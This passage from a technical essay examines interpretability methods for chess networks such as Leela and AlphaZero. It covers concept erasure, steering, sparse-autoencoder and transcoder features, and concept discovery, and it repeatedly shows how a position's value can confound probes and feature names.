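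*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* shows that this is a general danger. Its proof assumes that the concept's own features separate the labels perfectly, which should favour the probe because it has no accuracy to gain from other features. If other features also separate the labels of the examples closest to the boundary, a probe that maximises the margin between the classes still gives those features some weight, because this widens the margin. Repeatedly deleting such a probe's direction then damages the features that the main task needs.

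The experiments started with text classifiers that could not have used the concept. One classified whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". The researchers trained it only on examples with a single value of the concept, so removing the concept should have changed nothing. They then erased the concept by iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly deletes probe directions, using data sets in which concept and task were correlated to different degrees. Whenever there was a correlation, the sentence classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

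A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded from those drops that the classifiers relied on the concept. Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, by the time a classifier's accuracy began to fall, its predictions depended more on the concept than before the erasure, because the projections had mixed the concept into the features the classifier used.

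These results concern one older erasure method, and the proof assumes fixed features that each belong to either the concept or the task. LEACE, the exact method described earlier, avoids the repeated damage but still changes any feature correlated with the concept. Suppose a layer stores king safety K and value v in separate units with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7, and the value head uses only v. To remove all linear information about K from the layer, LEACE has to change the value unit to v − 0.7K, which has only 51% of the original variance. The network's evaluations therefore change substantially, even though the value head never used K.

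The opposite error is also possible, because the output may stay the same even when the network uses the concept heavily. Erasure leaves any nonlinear trace of the concept in place, and a later layer may recover it. The network may also hold the information in activations that the researcher did not edit, or recompute it from the piece locations that the skip connections carry forward.

The researchers propose checking a removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, and rejecting the method if it makes the classifier start using it. They also propose a spuriousness score:

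1 − (accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier)

taken as an absolute value, with both accuracies measured on the minority of examples where the usual correlation fails. For a material probe, these would be positions where the player with more material is losing. If the probe is right on 60% of them and a probe trained at a single level of value is right on 80%, its score is 0.25. Counterfactual examples, in which the concept changes and the rest stays the same, are another option they recommend. In chess these are the edited positions described earlier.

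The most useful comparison for an erasure test on a chess network is erasing value from the same layer. If erasing king safety and erasing value damage the same moves to a similar degree, the test has not separated them. Deleting an equal number of random directions shows how much of the damage comes from losing dimensions in general. It also helps to test a prediction specific to the concept. For example, erasing king safety should cause mistakes mostly in positions where a king is under attack.

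### Steering Leela towards riskier moves

Sandmann and colleagues carried out the largest steering experiment on a strong chess network. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer favours the solution but the final output does not. In 87.3% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play strongly enough to override a solution the network has already found.

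They measured what each layer favours by means of Stockfish 8's sub-scores. For every legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes a concept c, and averaged these changes using the policy's probabilities π(m):

Δc = Σ π(m) Δc_m

If the policy gives 70% probability to a move that reduces the opponent's threats by 0.4 pawns and 30% to one that increases them by 0.2, the average reduction is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22 pawns. In the early and middle layers, the favoured moves tended to create threats and expose the enemy king. In the late layers, they shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

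To steer the network, the team calculated the gradient of the final policy's average Δc, which is the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations raises that average fastest. They averaged the gradient over the 64 squares of 10,000 positions from computer games, which gave one vector of 768 numbers per concept and layer. They then scaled this vector to between 0.25 and 1.5 times the average length of the layer's activations, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations at every square.

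They tested each setting on 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, of which Leela alone solves 88.6%. For each of 200 random splits, they picked the best steering strength on one half of the puzzles and measured it on the other half. The best result, 92.4% solved, came from steering at layer 13, just before the final layer, to make the policy give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. When they also picked the concept and layer separately for each split, the average was 92.3%, and 180 of the 200 splits led to that same concept and layer.

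With steering at a fixed strength of half the average activation length, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The team then applied this setting to the 8,595 forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose it, and Leela solved 71.7% of them.

The net gain of 390 in 10,000 puzzles is a fairer measure of the effect than the 71.7%, because it also counts the puzzles lost. The 71.7% comes from puzzles chosen because Leela's final output is wrong, so a disturbance can only help there. Even without steering, reading the policy from the penultimate layer finds the first move in 43.7% of these forgotten puzzles, though it also loses 23.3% of the solved ones.

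As a control, the team tuned 50 random directions in the same way. The safety-related concepts clearly beat the average of these directions, so the improvement does not come from just any disturbance of that size. Other Stockfish concepts also beat the random directions, though by less. Three of the four safety-related concepts reached between 91.8% and 92.4% at their best layers. The fourth, the player's own king safety, helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%.

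Other concepts help partly because puzzle solutions are usually captures, checks or sacrifices, and many concepts favour such moves. The team measured how well each concept distinguishes these moves from the alternatives. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Threats by either side and the exposure of the enemy king steered even better than this relationship predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other concepts. That supports the team's account, although the most natural reading is that Leela's last layers are biased against risky forcing moves in general, with the opponent's threats as the best available proxy.

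The steering vector comes from the policy's move preferences rather than from a probe, so the experiment is limited evidence about concept probing. A gradient exists for any score one can assign to a move, including how far the piece travels towards the h-file. Steering along the vector shows that changing the policy's move preferences changes which puzzles Leela solves. It does not show that Leela's activations contain a separate quantity for the opponent's threats, or that a probe for threats would have found the same direction.

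The role of value is also open. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head gives the player a higher win probability after the correct move than after the move Leela chooses. This comparison uses the positions that arise after each move, so it doesn't show that the two heads contradict each other in the puzzle position. Neither head detects the win there, and the value head gives an average of 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the win probability is 75.6%.

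So the steering vector may be correcting a bias in move choice, or it may be raising a low evaluation that accompanies cautious moves. The team's comparison included Stockfish's total evaluation, and no split selected it, which is weak evidence against value as the explanation. But that total is a human-designed formula, and the gradient describes how the policy treats it. A direct test would take an equally long step along the gradient of Leela's own v at layer 13 and record how v changes under the original steering.

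Steering in an early layer worked almost as well. Steering layer 2 to make the policy favour exposing the enemy king solved 92.1% of puzzles, though it lost 186 that Leela had solved without steering. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its unsteered values through the intermediate layers. About three-quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the final layer. An early intervention can therefore have most of its effect many layers later, and reading only the steered layer or its neighbours would have missed it.

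### Unnatural activations

Each of these interventions produces activations that the network may never have encountered in training, so its response may reflect how it fails on unfamiliar activations more than how it normally works. Patching is less prone to this problem than steering or erasure, because the network itself computed the inserted activations. The combination can still be unnatural, since the patched square carries information from a different position than the other 63 squares.

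In Leela, the problem can begin with the input, because an altered board has no move history. When the look-ahead team tried different artificial histories, Leela's output usually stayed about the same but sometimes changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore retrained the network slightly to ignore the history, without weakening its play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* uses the same retrained version.

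Sandmann and colleagues kept the original network and combined each altered position with the history of the unaltered one, so the last move in the history no longer leads to the current board. They then repeated the patching twice, once with the history filled with copies of the current position and once with the retrained network. The results were qualitatively the same, so the mismatch between history and board does not explain them.

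For steering, the size of the step matters most. Karvonen found that too large a step makes his models produce illegal moves and random characters, and he accepted a skill vector only if more than 98% of moves stayed legal. The step in the Leela experiment was half the average length of a square's activation vector. If the step is at right angles to that vector, it makes the vector about 12% longer. Leela rescales activations in every layer, so everything else the square encodes shrinks by about 11%. A random step of the same length causes the same shrinkage, so random steps are a useful control for this side effect, although they are a poor control for position value.

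Researchers can also keep the edited activations within the range that real positions produce. If a probe's king-safety reading lies between −2 and 2 pawns in 95% of positions, a step that takes it to 6 tests the network on activations unlike those from real games. Testing several step sizes is more informative than testing one, because an effect that grows steadily from small steps is easier to attribute to the concept than one that appears only at the largest step.

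Researchers can also check whether steering keeps the policy and value heads consistent. A position's value should equal the average value of the positions that the network's moves lead to, weighted by the probability of each move. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela roughly satisfies this on forgotten puzzles without steering, with a win probability of 21.6% from the value head and 23.0% from the average. A researcher could repeat the comparison with the steered policy and value, using the unsteered network to evaluate the positions after each move. A much wider gap would mean that steering had made the heads inconsistent, so a change in the moves would be weaker evidence about how the network normally uses the concept.

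## Checking features found without concept labels

Every probe so far has started from a human concept and looked for it in the activations. A researcher can also split the activations into recurring components without labels, then find out what each one responds to. McGrath and colleagues did this for AlphaZero in the decomposition that revealed diagonal moves. They treat the interpretable components as further evidence that the network encodes human concepts.

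Finding features without concept labels removes one source of the value confound. If the fit uses no king-safety labels, it can't improve by using position value to predict them. But the confound can return when the researcher gives a component a chess name or selects positions for the fit based on their value.

### Splitting activations into features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. An encoder turns a vector of activations x into a long list of feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, which are never negative and mostly zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from them:

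x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is one feature's direction in activation space, and b is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few features active at once. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applies the method to chess and Othello models, using activations from the sixth layer.

A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of a layer's MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each square separately) and reconstructs the MLP's output (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). Its features therefore describe steps in a computation.

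Sparsity can merge a concept with value even without labels. Suppose attacks on the king usually occur in winning positions. A dictionary with separate features for "attack" and "winning" needs both to represent most attacking positions, while one with a combined "winning attack" feature needs only that feature. Optimising for sparsity may therefore favour the combined feature. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) warns more generally that without ground truth, nobody can verify whether such features are genuine or artefacts of the reconstruction.

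### How a feature gets its name

Researchers typically name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. For a feature that tracks value, these are the most one-sided positions, and in many of them the losing side's king is exposed. A strong player looking through twenty such boards could reasonably call the feature "king in danger".

A stricter check is to write the feature's name as a rule that a program can apply, then measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's activations where the rule holds, and recall is the share of cases satisfying the rule where the feature is active. This check reintroduces concept labels, because the rule labels each case. Searching a dictionary for the feature that best matches a rule therefore amounts to fitting a probe with one nonzero weight, chosen from thousands of candidates.

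The following invented example has 10,000 positions and the rule "the opponent's king is in danger".

| Band of v (invented data) | Positions | Opponent's king in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| −0.6 to 0.6 | 6,000 | 900 |
| Below −0.6 | 2,000 | 100 |

Suppose a feature fires in 80% of the positions in the top band and 5% of those in the middle band, whether or not the opponent's king is in danger. It fires in 1,900 positions, and the opponent's king is in danger in 845 of them. Its precision is 44%, more than double the 20% that a randomly firing feature would get, and its recall is 42%.

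For a value-matched comparison, the researcher keeps all 2,000 positions with a king in danger and adds positions without one, matching the number in each value band. The feature now fires in 845 positions of each kind. Its precision is 50%, the same as random firing would give when half the positions satisfy the rule. This is higher than the original 44%, so precision has to be compared with the share of positions in the set that satisfy the rule.

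The next table adds two invented features. At every level of value, the first fires in half of the positions where the king is in danger and in 5% of the positions where it isn't. The second fires only in positions in the top value band where the king is in danger, and it fires in 80% of those.

| What the feature responds to | Precision, all positions | Recall, all positions | Precision, matched set | Recall where v is above 0.6 | Recall elsewhere |
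|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning positions | 44% | 42% | 50% | 80% | 4.5% |
| Danger to the king | 71% | 50% | 91% | 50% | 50% |
| Winning attacks | 100% | 40% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The matched set exposes the feature for winning positions but not the one for winning attacks, which has perfect precision in both sets. "King in danger" would still be the wrong name for it, because it never fires when the attack is not winning. Only its recall in each band shows this. (As with matching for probes, real data need much narrower bands.)

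### A grandmaster-level Leela network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied these methods to BT4, a Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. They trained a transcoder for each MLP and a similar module, called Lorsa, for each attention layer. A Lorsa feature also shows which squares its information comes from. Each layer has 16,384 features of each kind, with 30 of each active on any square. The training data was 12.5 million positions from Lichess games, or 800 million squares.

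The reconstructions explain more than 60% of the variance in every module's output, but may leave up to 40% unexplained in some modules. Not finding a king-safety feature would therefore be weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, much higher than the 2.05 for individual MLP neurons. But a feature that fires in every winning position would also look consistent, so a high score does not confirm that a feature represents the concept it is named after.

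The team also wrote rules for 21 features out of nearly half a million. They count a feature as active on a square if its activation exceeds 10% of its maximum. The selection below uses the study's layer numbering, from 0 to 14.

| Feature | Layer | Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | 0 | Holds one of the player's pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Own knight's moves | 5 | The player's knight can reach it | 100% | 61.3% |
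| Opponent's queen threatens mate | 1 | Target of a mate-in-one threat by that queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Checkmate target | 13 | The player's queen or rook can give check there | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| High value | 14 | Any square, if predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Low value | 14 | Any square, if predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

As with the look-ahead probe, position value cannot explain features that pick out particular squares, such as those for the pawn and the knight. The tactical features also do far better than chance, since few squares on a typical board are targets of a mating threat. But they could still be confounded with value in a narrower way, if they mark the right squares only at some levels of value.

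The rule for the "checkmate target" feature, for example, tests for check, not mate. A feature that responds to available checks mainly when the player is winning would satisfy this rule, and its strongest activations could easily look like mates. Distinguishing such a feature from one that detects mate would require positions of similar value in which some of the available checks give mate and others do not.

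Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall of some features to feature splitting, where several narrow features each cover part of one human concept. That may explain the mate-threat feature, which fires on only a tenth of mate threats, but a feature that fires only when the threat decides the game would also have low recall. Calculating recall separately at each level of position value would help distinguish these explanations.

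Only the rules for the two value features refer to predicted value, and none of the tests holds it fixed. The two features confirm that the dictionary contains signals for who is winning, and they sit in the last layer, next to the value head. Since the team had already recorded predicted value for these rules, splitting the tactical features' results by value would have taken little extra work. The sample may also be small. Precision and recall come from at most 1,000 activations per feature, and if each square counts as a separate activation, a feature that fires across the whole board could reach that limit within a few dozen positions.

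The interventions are better evidence for some of the feature names. In the main case study, White can mate by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. One first-layer Lorsa feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along a rank. When the team copied its activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, and several later features for a queen attack on h7 switched off. In a separate test, removing the own-pawn feature on g2 raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% that resulted from deleting the pawn itself from the board.

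The last two figures nearly agree, which is strong evidence that the feature stands for the pawn. The rook result also fits the feature's name, because a lower evaluation alone would not explain abandoning h7 in particular. However, the policy head uses the square where a move lands, so copying almost anything onto h7 might disturb the move. The team could have checked this by copying an unrelated feature of the same size. Both successful tests also involve first-layer features for simple facts about the board, which were the least likely to be confounded with value. The late tactical features would need the comparison described earlier, with an equal step in value.

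Lin and colleagues argue that dictionary learning exposes a network's own representations more directly than probing does. This is a fair claim about the features, but people still name them, and those names have to pass the same tests as a probe. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports features for forks and pins in another chess transformer. Forks often win material, so a feature that matches a fork rule also needs to be tested on positions of similar value with and without forks.

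### Concepts from AlphaZero's preferred lines

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players may lack. Rules cannot define such concepts in advance, so the team used AlphaZero's search to find them.

From a starting position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. The team assumes that a concept motivating the choice should be more present in the preferred line. They look for the vector u with the smallest sum of absolute weights such that

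u · z⁺ₜ ≥ u · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations of one layer after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. They reverse the inequality for plans that prevent something. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so the difference also has to exceed some positive margin.) Adding rejected lines that branch off later in the search gives more constraints and reduces noise.

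This selection uses value directly. In the journal version, a line counts as rejected if the search gives it a worse value estimate or a lower visit count. The preprint requires a gap of at least 0.20 in value, 10% in visits, or both. The search tends to visit promising moves more often, so a gap in visits usually reflects value too. The two sets of activations therefore differ systematically in who is winning, and u can satisfy the constraints by tracking value.

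Whether a pure value direction can satisfy every constraint depends on whose turn it is. The value v describes the prospects of the player to move, so a preferred line that is better for White throughout has a higher v when White is to move and a lower v when Black is. If the constraints cover every step, a pure value direction violates half of them. But for concepts that concern only the side choosing the line, the team uses every second step, and a pure value direction can satisfy all the constraints. It could also do well on the sparsity objective, which favors compact signals, because value may be represented compactly in layer 19, the last layer of the trunk and one of the layers the team searched.

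The team discards pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary, so controlling for value by comparing lines of equal value would conflict with the method. A researcher could instead require u to be perpendicular to the value direction, or count how many of a concept's constraints the value direction satisfies by itself. This count is the equivalent of a value-only score.

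The method's filters give some protection. For each candidate, the team collected "prototypes", positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same constraints. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves on some prototypes, then tested it on others. This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty filter kept only vectors that could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

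If u encoded only value, most positions would qualify as prototypes, because the preferred line nearly always has the higher value. Training on prototypes would then be much like training on random positions. But students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which is evidence that u is not a pure value vector. They also improved more on random test positions, however, so the prototypes may have been better training material in general. A vector that mixes value with something else could favour positions where the choice of move matters a lot, and any student would learn more from these. Matching the random training positions to the prototypes on the value gap between the lines would test this.

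The novelty filter probably removes some vectors that encode only position value, since human games also contain winning and losing positions. It cannot identify vectors that combine value with a rarer signal.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* also finds features by contrasting optimal and suboptimal lines. These features need the same check, even though the method requires no concept labels.

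### What the grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the surviving concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The correct answer was always AlphaZero's move.

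| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The team reports a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because 13 whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 have a standard error across concepts of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it is probably not just noise, but it is much less certain than the reported error suggests.

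The team calls the result a proof of concept. They acknowledge that puzzle difficulty varied and that the study phase may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The team gave the student networks random positions as a control, but the grandmasters had no similar control. Someone who spends hours with AlphaZero's analysis may become better at predicting its moves in any position.

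This kind of improvement is weak evidence about whether the vectors encode value. A grandmaster could learn that AlphaZero rates long-term piece activity more highly, and material less highly, than they do. Their moves would then agree with AlphaZero's more often because their evaluation had moved closer to its own, even if the puzzles shared no narrower concept. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This line does not simply maximise material, but it is as consistent with a vector that encodes value as with one that encodes a specific attacking plan.

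The team admits that it may not be immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common, or what makes them a distinct concept for AlphaZero. The puzzles may share an idea too subtle to put into words, or only the fact that AlphaZero's move is better than the natural one. To help interpret the vectors, the team linked them in a graph to vectors for labelled concepts, including Stockfish's. The vector for this concept, for example, has a positive link to White's space. But two vectors may be linked only because both contain part of the value direction, so the vectors also need to be compared with that direction.

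A follow-up could give half the players puzzles from a discovered concept and the other half puzzles selected using the value direction. Both sets would have the same gap in value between AlphaZero's move and the next best move. The preprint uses value estimates to filter puzzles but does not control this gap. If the first group improved more than the second on new puzzles from the concept, the concept vector would have to encode something besides value that people can learn.
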